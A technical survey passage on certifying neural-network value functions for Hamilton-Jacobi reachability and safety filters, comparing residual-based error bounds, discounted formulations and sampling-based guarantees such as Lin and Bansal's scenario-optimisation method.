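After the fifth round, further fine-tuning could not bring even the sampled loss below 0.2187, so the best certified bound was 0.243. Verification took about 2.75 hours in total, compared with 17 minutes for the training listed in the table. Tightening the target from 0.27 to 0.243 doubled the proof time for the same network. Counterexamples took seconds or minutes to find.

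In the paper's text, the initial disk has R² = 0.5, which is a radius of 0.71. Lowering the initial function by 0.243 would increase the disk's radius to 0.86 and its area by 49%. A figure caption in the same paper gives the initial radius as 0.25 instead, in which case the same shift would increase the radius to 0.55 and multiply the area by almost five.

This is a loose bound for a system with two variables and a one-second horizon. Yang and colleagues' final proof of invariance for a double integrator took half a second. The two results are not directly comparable, because theirs concerns a fixed policy in discrete time. Their solver also had an easier statement to prove, since it only had to check what happens from states the network marks safe.

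Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network, because every extra layer or neuron makes the formulas more complex. Their software includes a pursuit problem, but the paper gives verification times only for the double integrator. They add that the same formula can be used with an empirical limit on the loss. The result is then an estimate, not a proof, because the largest sampled error may be smaller than the largest actual error.

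### A tight bound that certifies nothing

How useful a value-error bound is also depends on which value function it refers to. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a value function that suits reinforcement learning. This function adds up a cost instead of taking the worst margin. The cost is negative while the system is inside a target region and zero elsewhere, so the value is negative if the system can reach the target in time and zero if it cannot.

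They again used the double integrator, with both variables between −2.5 and 2.5, and certified that the residual is at most 0.1. With their settings, this corresponds to a value error of at most 0.1. The network differed from a numerical solution by only about 0.01, roughly a tenth of the certified limit.

CARe then uses the bound to enclose the set of states that can reach the target. States where the network's output is below −0.1 certainly belong to the set, and states where it is above +0.1 certainly do not. But this value function is never positive, so if the bound is correct, the output never exceeds +0.1 and the outer enclosure is always the whole box. If the target is a region to avoid, the certificate therefore cannot show that any state is safe, however small the error is.

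CARe's original value function does not have this defect, because the worst margin is positive at safe states and grows with distance from danger. A bound on the value error can separate safe states from unsafe ones only where the magnitude of the true value exceeds the bound.

### Why small residuals can be out of reach

CARe's bound is loose partly because verification takes so much computing time, which a faster verifier could reduce. Kinks in the true value function are a harder obstacle, because a smooth network can come as close as desired to a function with a kink and still have a large residual.

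The simplest example is the equation |u′| = 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends. Its viscosity solution is u = 1 − |x|, the distance to the nearer end, which has a kink at x = 0. Any smooth function that is zero at both ends has zero slope somewhere in between. There, |u′| is 0 instead of 1, so the residual is 1. A smooth function that rounds off the kink more tightly is closer to the true solution, but its largest residual is still 1.

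Allowing a small boundary error hardly helps. If the function is within ε₁ of zero at both ends of the interval, which has length 2, its end values differ by at most 2ε₁. Its slope is therefore at most ε₁ in size somewhere in the interval, and the residual there is at least 1 − ε₁.

The same thing happens in reachability problems. In the funnel example, the margin is y − 2|x|, and the true value V* with τ seconds left is the smaller of y − 2|x| and y − τ. V* has a kink where the two are equal, at 2|x| = τ.

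On the outer side of the kink, D_tV is 0 and H is +1. On the inner side, D_tV is 1 and H is −1. Both sides satisfy D_tV + min{0, H} = 0. If a smooth function is close to V*, its slopes must change from one side's values to the other's. Halfway between them, D_tV is 1/2 and H is 0, so the residual is 1/2. The closer the function is to V*, the closer its slopes get, at some point, to these halfway values. A network accurate to a thousandth of a metre would therefore have a CARe bound of about half a metre for a one-second horizon.

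The residual at this kink is positive, so it invalidates only the upper half of the bound. A solver that checked only the lower limit on the residual could still certify the network as a safe underestimate.

Other kinks cause problems for the lower half. When a vehicle heads straight for a round obstacle and can pass it equally well on either side, V* has a valley along the centre line. In a smooth approximation, the bottom of the valley has no sideways slope, so steering cannot raise the function there, and forward motion lowers it. The residual is therefore negative and does not shrink as the approximation improves. Jang and Xiao's network avoids this by taking the maximum of four smooth functions, which can have a sharp valley.

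Solanki and colleagues do not explain why their fine-tuning stalled at 0.2187. The 16-neuron network may have been too small, or a kink in the true value may have kept the residual high. A larger network would help only in the first case.

A network that also has kinks could follow V* more closely. But the funnel showed that checking the equation only where the network has a gradient would not be enough. The 2026 follow-up states its theorem for functions with kinks and bounds the residual using the smooth test functions that define viscosity solutions, but its experiment uses a smooth sine network.

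### Convergence without a number

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves a result that sounds similar to CARe's. If the DeepReach loss tends to zero along a sequence of networks, then the largest difference between their values and V* on any bounded region also tends to zero. The theorem holds regardless of how training finds these networks.

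A trained network has some positive loss, and the theorem gives no error bound for that loss and no threshold below which the error would stay under, for example, 0.1. Hofgard leaves the rate of convergence to future work.

The comparison argument behind CARe provides a rate. Hofgard measures the boundary error |W(T, x) − ℓ(x)| and the residual of min{D_tW + H, ℓ − W} = 0, the other common form of the equation. If their largest values over the domain are h₁ and h₂, shifting W down and up as before gives

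|W − V*| ≤ h₁ + (1 + T − t)h₂.

The extra h₂ appears because this form allows W to exceed the current margin by up to h₂. The bound requires the true maxima, but Hofgard's training estimates them from 65,000 sampled points per step, so proving the bound would still require a solver.

Hofgard assumes that optimal trajectories stay in a bounded region, which corresponds to the domain condition for CARe. He also assumes that V* is smooth enough to satisfy the equation everywhere in the ordinary sense, and proves that networks with arbitrarily small loss then exist. Such networks would exist despite the kink in the funnel, because V* equals the margin there and the term ℓ − W keeps the residual of a suitable network small. But where V* has a valley, as it does in front of a round obstacle, no sequence of smooth networks can bring the largest residual to zero, so the convergence theorem does not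 apply.

He sees no problem with the smoothness assumption in his test case, a collision between two aircraft. But the margin there is the distance between the aircraft minus a constant, so it has a kink where the distance is zero. At the deadline, V* equals the margin and therefore has the same kink.

The experiments support training on the largest error, which Solanki and colleagues also do in part. Hofgard started from a DeepReach model that had trained for about 16 hours on the average error. The model was least accurate where the aircraft faced each other. About five minutes of fine-tuning on the largest sampled error noticeably reduced the maximum difference from a grid solution.

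## Why an infinite horizon makes error bounds harder

CARe's error bound, ε₁ + ε₂(T − t), grows with the time left until the deadline, but a safety filter usually has to protect a system for as long as the system runs. With ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.01 metres per second, the bound is 1 centimetre over one second, 60 centimetres over a minute and 36 metres over an hour.

A better proof could not stop this growth, because the error can equal the bound. For example, the true value of a parked car without an engine is its present margin ℓ. The function W = ℓ + ε₂(T − t) equals ℓ at the deadline and has a residual of size ε₂ at all earlier times. It overstates the true value by ε₂(T − t), which is exactly the bound. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) derives a correction of the same form for systems with random noise, where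 the value is a probability. With a residual of 0.01 per second, that correction reaches 1 after 100 seconds, which makes the bound useless.

Invariance certificates do not have this problem, because induction extends their one-step proof to any number of steps without any loss.

### One equation, many solutions

The infinite-horizon value satisfies min{ℓ − V, H(x, ∇V)} = 0, but a function with zero residual in this equation can still have a large error. Removing the deadline makes the equation independent of time, so a solver could bound the residual once for all horizons, but this would not bound the error.

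In the braking example, the constant function W = −5 solves the equation exactly. Its gradient is zero, so H is zero, and ℓ − W = p + 5 is positive throughout the box, where p runs from 0 to 8, so the smaller of the two terms is zero everywhere. V* is 8 for a car standing 8 metres from the wall, so W is wrong by up to 13 metres. The set of states that W classifies as safe is empty, and therefore trivially invariant.

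V* − 3 is another exact solution in the box. It has the same gradient as V*, so H is still zero, and ℓ − W is at least 3. It marks a state safe only if the car can stop 3 metres short of the wall, and those states form a control-invariant set. Any positive constant can replace the 3. These solutions fail once the domain includes cars backing away from the wall, because H and ℓ − W are both positive there. The constant −5 still solves the equation on this larger domain.

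On a finite horizon, the terminal condition V(T, x) = ℓ(x) excludes all of these functions. An infinite horizon has no terminal condition, so the result depends on where the computation starts. An iterative grid method that starts from ℓ converges down to V*, but one that starts from the constant −5 stays there. Akametalu and colleagues note that if the margin never falls below some number −L, every constant below −L is a fixed point of the update. Training a network on the residual alone has the same problem, and Yang and colleagues note that it usually needs a particular initialisation or architecture to reach the right solution.

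The extra solutions are less of a problem for invariance. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) study a version in which the margin is only a label, safe or unsafe, and the controller picks from a finite list of actions. They prove that every exact solution, except the one that marks every state unsafe, marks a control-invariant safe set that the system can never enter from outside. So any other exact solution of the undiscounted equation certifies invariance, even when it is far from the true value.

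Training can still end at the useless exception, much as Yang and colleagues' claimed sets shrank to nothing. Castellano and colleagues counter this by giving the network states they already know to be safe. Their theorem also requires the equation to hold exactly everywhere, but training can enforce it only at sampled transitions.

### Small residuals and jumps in the value

The constant −5 is a conservative estimate, but a small residual can also accompany a dangerous error. Suppose a car without brakes rolls towards a wall at 1 centimetre per second, and let W = ℓ, the distance to the wall. Then ℓ − W is zero and H is −0.01, so the residual has magnitude 0.01. W classifies every position in front of the wall as safe, although the car will hit the wall from all of them.

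W does guarantee safety for a limited time. If W never exceeds ℓ and H is at least −ε everywhere, W falls by at most ε per second under the greedy control, so the system stays safe for at least W(x)/ε seconds. For a car 1 metre away, this gives 100 seconds, which is exactly when it reaches the wall. Permanent safety requires H to be non-negative at the edge of the claimed set, without even a small tolerance below zero.

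The infinite-horizon value can also be discontinuous. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, list this as a second defect of the undiscounted formulation, next to its many solutions. A simple unstable system shows the effect:

ẋ = x + u, −1/2 ≤ u ≤ 1/2, with ℓ = 1 − |x|, cut off at −1.

If |x| is at most 1/2, the control can hold the state in place, so V* = 1 − |x|, which is 1/2 at the edge. Just beyond the edge, the control is too weak to stop the state from running away, so V* is −1. A continuous network must be wrong by at least 0.75 somewhere near this jump, however long it trains, so no value-error bound below 0.75 is possible. However, the continuous function 1/2 − |x| is an invariance certificate for exactly the true safe set.

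With a finite horizon, V* is continuous in this example, but it becomes steeper as the horizon grows. A state that starts slightly beyond the edge moves away from it exponentially, so after 5 seconds its distance from the edge has grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The slope of V* near the edge is therefore also about 148 for a 5-second horizon.

Choi and colleagues avoid both defects by working forwards from a given set of starting states instead of backwards from the unsafe states. Their value function is continuous and is the only solution of its equation, but it may have kinks, so they do not use it directly as a certificate. They train a smooth function that satisfies the equation as an inequality, and prove that any such function is a control barrier function.

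### Discounting and its error bound

The usual remedy for non-uniqueness is a discount factor. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) used one to learn safe sets and safety policies in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*. They checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions, then applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adds a discount for the same reason.

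When the controller is free to choose u, the discounted equation given earlier for a fixed policy becomes

V_γ(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), max over u of V_γ(f(x, u))},

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

Let B[W] be the result of putting a function W into the right-hand side. If two functions W₁ and W₂ differ by at most D, then their best next-step values also differ by at most D. Taking the minimum with ℓ cannot widen that gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so B[W₁] and B[W₂] differ by at most γD. This is the contraction property. It implies that the equation has at most one solution, because B leaves a solution unchanged but would shrink the gap between two different ones.

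The same property gives an error bound. Suppose W and B[W] never differ by more than r, the largest residual, and let E be the largest distance between W and V_γ. Since V_γ = B[V_γ],

E ≤ r + γE, and therefore E ≤ r/(1 − γ).

This bound has no deadline, but it grows as γ approaches 1.

| γ | 1/(1 − γ), in steps | Error bound for a residual of 0.01 | Largest residual of W = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
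| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.013 |

With a discount factor γ, the error bound is the residual per step multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which acts as an effective horizon measured in steps. The bound therefore grows with this effective horizon instead of the horizon length T. At 20 steps a second, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 5 seconds.

The last column shows how well discounting detects the false solution from the braking example. With discounting, the residual of W = −5 is (1 − γ)(p + 5) instead of zero. But at γ = 0.999 it is at most 0.013, so a network with this residual could look well trained while being wrong by 13 metres.

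### A safe set that is too large

The bound limits the distance to V_γ, which can be far above V* but never below it. Substituting V* into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives (1 − γ)ℓ + γV*, which is at least V* because ℓ ≥ V*. Repeating the update never lowers the function, and the iterates converge to V_γ.

A car without brakes that rolls 1 metre per step towards a wall shows how large the difference can be. The margin falls at every step, so V_γ is a weighted average of all future margins. From d metres away, if the wall were not solid, it would be

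V_γ = d − γ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 this is d − 9, so a car 12 metres from the wall has a value of +3 and counts as safe, although it reaches the wall in 12 steps. At γ = 0.99 the error starts further out, but cars more than 99 metres away still count as safe even though they also hit the wall.

An error bound around V_γ can therefore prove that a state is unsafe, but a safety filter needs proof that a state is safe forever, and no value of W provides that. If W is within ε of V_γ and W(x) is below −ε, then V*(x) is negative and the state is unsafe.

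A sufficiently high discounted value can prove safety for a limited time. Akametalu and colleagues cut the margin off at −L and L and define, in continuous time and without a disturbance,

Z(x) = L + max over controls of the minimum over t of (ℓ(x(t)) − L)e^(−λt),

where λ is the discount rate. If the system must violate the constraint by time T, then Z is below L(1 − e^(−λT)). A state with a higher Z is therefore safe until T. With L = 8 metres and λ = 0.01 per second, the threshold is 0.76 metres for 10 seconds and 3.6 metres for a minute. For a learned approximation of Z, the designer must add its error bound to the threshold. As T grows, the threshold approaches L, the largest value that Z can take.

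Castellano and colleagues object to discounting on similar grounds. They note that developers often compensate with a stricter threshold, but argue that this still does not preserve safety forever when the approximation has finite accuracy.

### Discounting that keeps the sign

Two 2026 papers change the formulation so that discounting no longer enlarges the safe set. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margin directly. They present the theory for reaching a target and say that the avoidance version is analogous. In the notation used here, it is

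V_λ(x) = max over controls of the minimum over t of e^(−λt) ℓ(x(t)).

Apart from borderline cases, V_λ is negative exactly when every control leads to a violation, because e^(−λt) is positive. An update over σ seconds is a contraction with factor e^(−λσ), so the solution is unique.

El-Hajj and colleagues also prove that a numerical scheme's solution differs from the true discounted value by at most the error of one numerical update, divided by 1 − e^(−λσ). The contraction argument extends this bound to a trained network. If a solver proves that the network's residual never exceeds r, then the network is within r/(1 − e^(−λσ)) of V_λ.

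For safety over an infinite horizon, however, this bound cannot certify any state as safe. Discounting shrinks every bounded margin towards zero as time passes, so V_λ is never positive and is zero at every safe state. An approximation with any error cannot separate zero from a slightly negative number. Akametalu and colleagues considered this formula in 2018 and rejected it for a related reason. Discounting should make later events count for less, but it makes later positive margins smaller, and therefore more likely to be the minimum.

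A finite horizon helps only if it is short. With a discount rate of λ = 0.1 per second and a horizon of one minute, a car parked 1 metre from a wall has a discounted value of 2.5 millimetres, so the error bound would have to be smaller than that to confirm that the car is safe.

*Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) uses a discounted form of the running-cost value that CARe's developers certified. The sign is again exact and the update is again a contraction. But like the undiscounted version, this value has the defect of being zero at every safe state if the target is the region to avoid.

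Solanki and colleagues also show that, as the time step shrinks, the residual of one update, divided by the step length, approaches the residual of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Together with the contraction, this gives an error bound of about ρ/λ, where ρ is the largest Hamilton-Jacobi residual and λ is the discount rate. Shortening the time step therefore does not loosen the bound, but reducing the discount rate does. With ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for λ = 0.1 and 10 for λ = 0.001.

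### Relative bounds for total-cost problems

Liu proves infinite-horizon error bounds without a discount for controllers that bring a system to rest at the lowest total cost. The running cost is a penalty Q(x), which is zero only at the rest state, plus a penalty on control effort. Let C*(x) be the lowest total cost from x, and let W be a learned approximation of C* with W = 0 at the rest state. The residual r(x) is the minimum, over all controls, of the running cost plus the rate of change of W. It is zero everywhere when W = C*.

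Liu's condition is |r(x)| ≤ εQ(x), so the permitted residual shrinks as the system approaches rest. It must hold on a region {W ≤ c} that does not touch the edge of the domain. The proof follows W along trajectories:

- Under the controller derived from W, W falls at least (1 − ε) times as fast as cost accumulates. W ends at zero, so this controller's total cost is at most W/(1 − ε).
- Under any controller that brings the system to rest, W falls at most (1 + ε) times as fast as cost accumulates. Hence W ≤ (1 + ε)C*.

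Together these give |W − C*| ≤ εC*. They also imply that the derived controller's cost is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the minimum, a relative excess of at most 2ε/(1 − ε).

The first half needs only the upper limit, r ≤ εQ. This limit alone makes W a control Lyapunov function, a positive function that some control can keep decreasing until the system is at rest. The lower limit, r ≥ −εQ, is necessary only for proving that W does not greatly overstate the lowest cost.

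Liu explains with an example why the tolerance must be relative to the running cost. The system is ẋ = −x, with no control, and the running cost is x². The state after t seconds is xe^(−t), and the total cost is x²/2. The residual is

r(x) = δ·log 2 / |log |x||, with r(0) = 0,

for |x| < 1/2. It never exceeds δ, which can be as small as one likes. The error in W is the integral of r along the trajectory, which is

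δ·log 2 · ∫ dt / (t + |log |x||), from t = 0 to infinity.

This integral is infinite. The residual does tend to zero as the state approaches rest, but too slowly for the total to stay finite.

A differentiable network with W(0) = 0 cannot have exactly this residual, because its residual shrinks at least in proportion to |x| near zero, but the conclusion still holds. Suppose the residual is δ until |x| falls to a tiny distance η, then shrinks smoothly to zero at x = 0. The trajectory takes log(|x|/η) seconds to get that close, so the error is at least δ·log(|x|/η), which grows without limit as η shrinks. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.000001, the error at x = 1/4 is at least 0.12, about four times the true cost of 0.031.

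With a relative tolerance, r and εQ both vanish at the rest state, so a solver may report spurious counterexamples there. Liu therefore corrects the network so that its value and gradient are zero at that state. The solver then proves the inequality inside a small ball around the rest state by bounding the second derivatives of r, and checks it directly outside the ball.

Liu tested this on an inverted pendulum with two state variables, both between −1 and 1. The first test used a fixed controller, whose total cost satisfies the simpler Lyapunov equation. The second used the optimal-control equation.

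| Hidden units | Certified ε, fixed controller | Time (seconds) | Certified ε, optimal control | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0016 | 23 | 0.0013 | 27 |
| 200 | 0.000095 | 32 | 0.0022 | 28 |
| 400 | 0.000033 | 120 | 0.00022 | 132 |
| 800 | 0.000018 | 487 | 0.00014 | 654 |

For the largest network, the derived controller's objective value is at most 0.028% above the minimum possible. Larger networks generally gave tighter bounds, although the 200-unit network did worse than the 100-unit one on the optimal-control equation.

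These bounds are far tighter than the 0.243 that CARe took hours to certify for a 16-neuron network. Part of the difference comes from the verifier. Liu used α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds layer by layer on a graphics processor, while CARe uses dReal. Liu's problem is probably easier too, since a pronounced kink in C* would have kept the residual of a smooth network high. Liu says certification remains challenging in higher dimensions.

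### What reachability lacks

Liu's theorem does not carry over directly to safety, because the safety objective, the worst margin along a trajectory, has no running cost Q. With Q = 0, the condition |r| ≤ εQ requires the residual r to be exactly zero. Solanki and colleagues' formulation does have a running cost, but it is zero at every state outside the region to avoid, and those are the states a filter has to certify.

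Reachability also lacks a reference point that fixes the solution. For the Lyapunov equation, *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) proves that requiring the solution to be zero at a stable rest state makes it unique. Without that requirement, adding any constant to a solution gives another one. The rest state plays the same role as the final time in a finite-horizon problem, since every trajectory approaches it and the value there is known. A safe system may have no such state. For example, a car can stop at any distance from the wall, and an aircraft may circle forever.

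In some problems, a designer can supply the reference values by hand. The braking car stops within 4 seconds from any speed in the box, and the true value of a stopped car is its distance to the wall. Suppose a solver proves that W is within ε₁ of ℓ at every stopped state, and that under full braking W changes by at most ε₂ per second. V* stays constant under full braking, so

|W − V*| ≤ ε₁ + 4ε₂,

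with no deadline. If ε₁ is zero and ε₂ is 0.01, the error is at most 4 centimetres for all time. The constant −5 passes the second check but fails the first. The solver must also cover positions up to 8 metres behind the wall's face, because braking trajectories from unsafe states end there.

This argument relies on full braking being the best control and stopping the car within a known time. For a system without a control known to have both properties, the designer has neither the reference values nor the time limit.

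## Guarantees from running the learned controller

A solver has to account for every state, which restricts it to small networks and few variables. Simulation scales further. Given a model of the system, one can start from a random state, let the learned controller act, and check whether the system violates the constraint. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) turned such tests into a guarantee for DeepReach networks with up to nine state variables. The guarantee does not bound the network's distance from V*, although they call it an "error bound".

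### What the error measures

A learned function W induces a policy π, its greedy control, whose policy value function up to the deadline T is V^π. Lin and Bansal define their error as

δ = max { W(x) : V^π(x) ≤ 0 },

with W taken at the starting time. In words, δ is the highest value that W gives to any state from which the induced policy fails. They then raise the threshold for safety from 0 to δ, so the claimed set shrinks from {W ≥ 0} to {W > δ}. If δ is 0.3, a state with W = 0.2 no longer counts as safe.

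The remaining states, where W > δ, are safe under the policy π because W is at most δ at every state from which π fails. Since V* is never below V^π, these states also belong to the true safe set. The proof does not use the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so it holds for any function W and any policy π.

The definition of δ does not involve V*, and δ is not the largest gap between W and V^π. For example, a state with W = 8 and V^π = 0.1 does not affect δ, because the policy succeeds there, and a state with W = 0.3 and V^π = −5 contributes only 0.3. An upper bound on W − V^π at every state would also bound δ, but knowing δ does not bound the gap.

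In the braking car example, δ can differ greatly from the value error. The certificate p − 8v² is up to 120 metres below V*, but its induced policy always brakes fully and so fails only where V* ≤ 0. W is at most zero at those states, so δ is zero. The rippled function V* + 0.01·sin(1000v) is within a centimetre of V*, but its induced policy eventually drives the car into the wall from every state in the box. Its δ is therefore 8.01, the highest value W takes, and the shifted set is empty. If the policy is always to brake fully instead, the same function has a δ of at most 0.01.

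So δ describes a function together with a policy. For a safety filter, δ is in one way more useful than a value-error bound, because it comes with a backup policy. Lin and Bansal state their theorem for V*, but they prove the stronger result that π itself keeps the system safe until T. However, δ does not measure how many truly safe states the set leaves out.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) verifies a fixed controller that acts on imperfect perception. It leaves finding the best control under these conditions to future work, because the standard Hamilton-Jacobi equation assumes that the controller knows the state exactly.

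### How many simulations are enough

Finding δ exactly would require a search over all states. Lin and Bansal estimate it from samples instead:

1. Draw N random states from the current claimed set, which at first is the whole state space.
2. Simulate the induced policy from each state until T.
3. If any simulation fails, raise the threshold to the highest W among the failed states and return to step 1 with new samples.
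4. If none fails, stop.

The search usually ended after three or four rounds. The guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, a method that replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition on a random sample. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then, with confidence at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of the final set is unsafe. Here ε is a probability, not a distance between values. Lin and Bansal use ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, so N is 2,000 × (36.84 + 1), or 75,683 simulations per round.

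The number of state variables does not appear in the formula because, if more than a fraction ε of a set were unsafe, N random samples would all pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N, whatever the set looks like. For ε = 0.001, about 36,800 samples bring this probability below 10⁻¹⁶.

Lin and Bansal's formula requires about twice as many samples. The extra samples compensate for repeated rounds, since each round gives an unsafe set another chance to pass and so raises the total error probability. With 75,683 samples, the error probability per round is about 10⁻³³, so even after a thousand rounds the total would be far below 10⁻¹⁶.

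### Three cars and a rocket

In the multi-vehicle problem, three cars steer at constant speed and must not collide. Each car has three state variables, for a total of nine. The level shift removed 26% of the set that DeepReach had marked safe. Lin and Bansal then tested a million new states from the remaining set, and five failed.

The rocket, which has six state variables, has to reach a landing zone, so the inequalities reverse and the claimed set contains the states from which the rocket reaches the zone in time. Again, five in a million test states failed. All 20 trajectories that Lin and Bansal plotted reached the zone.

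These failure rates are 200 times lower than the permitted 0.001. The exact δ would have excluded every failure, so the estimated δ was slightly too low for the cars and slightly too high for the rocket.

A single threshold for the whole state space can exclude much of the safe set. Lin and Bansal showed this by stopping training early on a three-variable problem in which one car avoids a disk. The worst errors occurred at headings near 180 degrees, but these errors raised the threshold to 0.37 everywhere. Lin and Bansal then trained a second network to predict where the policy would fail, divided the states into ten groups by its predictions, and gave each group its own threshold. This made the recovered set 35% larger. With a fully trained network, δ was −0.0016, so the correction slightly enlarged the claimed set.

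### Accepting some failures

The 2022 method rejects a set as soon as one sample fails, so a few bad states can force a large reduction. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) let some samples fail and weaken the guarantee accordingly. If k of N samples fail, they choose ε so that

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

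The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. For k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N.

In the three-car problem, requiring zero failures gave a set that covered 56% of the state space and was 99.999% safe. Accepting 99.974% safety, which corresponds to 731 failures in 3,684,118 simulations, enlarged the set to 81% of the state space. This made the set 45% larger but raised the permitted share of unsafe states 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%.

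The formula applies to a set chosen before sampling. A designer who compares many thresholds on the same samples must divide β among them, which weakens the guarantee only slightly when β is 10⁻¹⁶.

Lin and Bansal derive the same formula from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on held-out examples to set a limit that holds for the next example with a chosen probability. For a learned safe set, conformal prediction and scenario optimisation therefore give the same guarantee. Lin and Bansal also prove that split conformal prediction, the usual form of the method, is a special case of scenario optimisation, and believe they were the first to show a strong link between the two. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, still say that earlier work lacked a clear connection. They derive guarantees for each method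 from the other, including known scenario bounds from conformal prediction.

In the 2023 paper, Lin and Bansal also retrain W on the simulated outcomes. The largest set without failures is {V^π > 0}, so they fit W to V^π while keeping the original policy. The training loss weights errors that overstate safety a thousand times as heavily as errors that understate it. The table gives the share of the state space recovered at 99.99% safety.

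| Problem | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last problem, the original network had no usable threshold, although its policy could land the rocket safely from at least 19% of the state space. Retraining moves W towards V^π, which is the right direction for a guarantee about the policy, although it may take W further from V*.

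Part of the rocket's gain came from trajectories that leave the region DeepReach was trained on. A simulation can follow the rocket outside that region, but a certified residual gives no guarantee there.

### Up to 40 variables, for one second

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, applied the same test to larger systems. They describe δ as a "bound on the value function error", although they obtain it by Lin and Bansal's method. Their own contribution is to train DeepReach on approximate values as well as on the equation. They get these values by simulating many random control sequences from each of a sample of states and keeping the best outcome for each state.

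| System | State variables | Recovered with DeepReach alone | Recovered with simulated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Publisher-subscriber network | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% |

The percentages are shares of the state space at 99.9% safety. The quadrotor has to avoid only one thin cylinder, and the states in collision fill about 3% of the state space.

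Average value error is a poor substitute for testing the policy, as results on a simpler drone problem show. A network trained on about ten million simulated values, without the equation, had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 7.81 for DeepReach, but neither network yielded a verified safe set. Feng, Qiu and Bansal attribute the first network's failure to noise in its values, which made the induced policy inaccurate. Their combined method reduced the error to 0.009 and recovered a safe set covering 24.6% of the state space; the true safe set covers 26.2%.

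The horizon was one second for all three systems in the table. Feng, Qiu and Bansal also used the racing car's value function in a safety filter, which they ran for 25 seconds at a time. In the run they plot, the filtered car completed a lap without a collision, but the statistical guarantee covers only the first second after the induced policy takes over.

### Why 99.9% safe is not invariant

An invariance certificate covers every state in the certified set, so it doesn't need the assumptions about where the system starts that a percentage of safe states requires. The unstable system ẋ = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1/2 and the constraint |x| ≤ 1, shows why exceptions matter. Its true safe set is |x| ≤ 0.5. If a network claims |x| ≤ 0.5005 instead, only 0.1% of the claimed states are unsafe.

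Suppose a filter monitors the state continuously and intervenes only at the edge of the claimed set. If the main controller keeps pushing outwards, the filter always takes over at 0.5005, where the control is already too weak to hold the state back. The state keeps moving outwards and violates the constraint after 6.9 seconds. The failure rate is 0.1% for randomly chosen states but 100% for the states in which the filter acts.

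Five-second simulations would not reveal the problem, no matter how many were run. Starting from 0.5005, the state reaches only 0.574 in that time, so every sample would pass.

Longer simulations would expose this error, since about 76 of 75,683 samples would fail. But if the unsafe band were a thousand times thinner, there would be a 93% chance that all the samples pass. The filter would still take over too late, and the system would fail after about 14 seconds.

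*Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (Wang and Jungers, 2019) defines the form of invariance that sampling can establish. A set Z is ε almost-invariant if the states in Z that leave it in one step have total probability at most ε. Wang and Jungers study systems with unknown equations and no control input, and draw starting states uniformly from the constraint set.

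Every trajectory can eventually leave an almost-invariant set. Suppose the set is the interval from 0 to 1, and the state moves 0.001 to the right at each step. Only states above 0.999 leave at the next step, so the interval is 0.001 almost-invariant, but every state has left after 1,001 steps. Induction fails because the small chance of leaving recurs at each step, and the dynamics can move all states into the region from which they leave.

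Wang and Jungers avoid this problem by following each sampled trajectory for a long time and recording when it first violates the constraint. Let t* be the latest such time in the sample. With ln β / ln(1 − ε) samples, they have confidence 1 − β that at most a fraction ε of states first violate the constraint after t*. The result still allows exceptions, and it assumes that one can recognise a trajectory that will never violate the constraint. In practice, they stop a simulation after a long horizon if the state stays close to states it has already visited.

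### A filter changes which states occur

The difference between sampled states and the states that arise when a filter runs also affects conformal methods. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) measures how far a learned value W exceeds the outcome of its own policy. It uses 10,000 simulated states to compute a correction q that covers this excess with probability 1 − α. The filter switches to the learned safety policy when W − q is no longer positive at the predicted next state.

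Unlike δ, this correction bounds the gap between W and the policy's outcome. But Tabbara and colleagues measure that outcome with a discounted value, which can be positive even when the policy later fails. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of states is the same when the filter runs as it was during calibration. They acknowledge that changing the switching threshold changes that mix.

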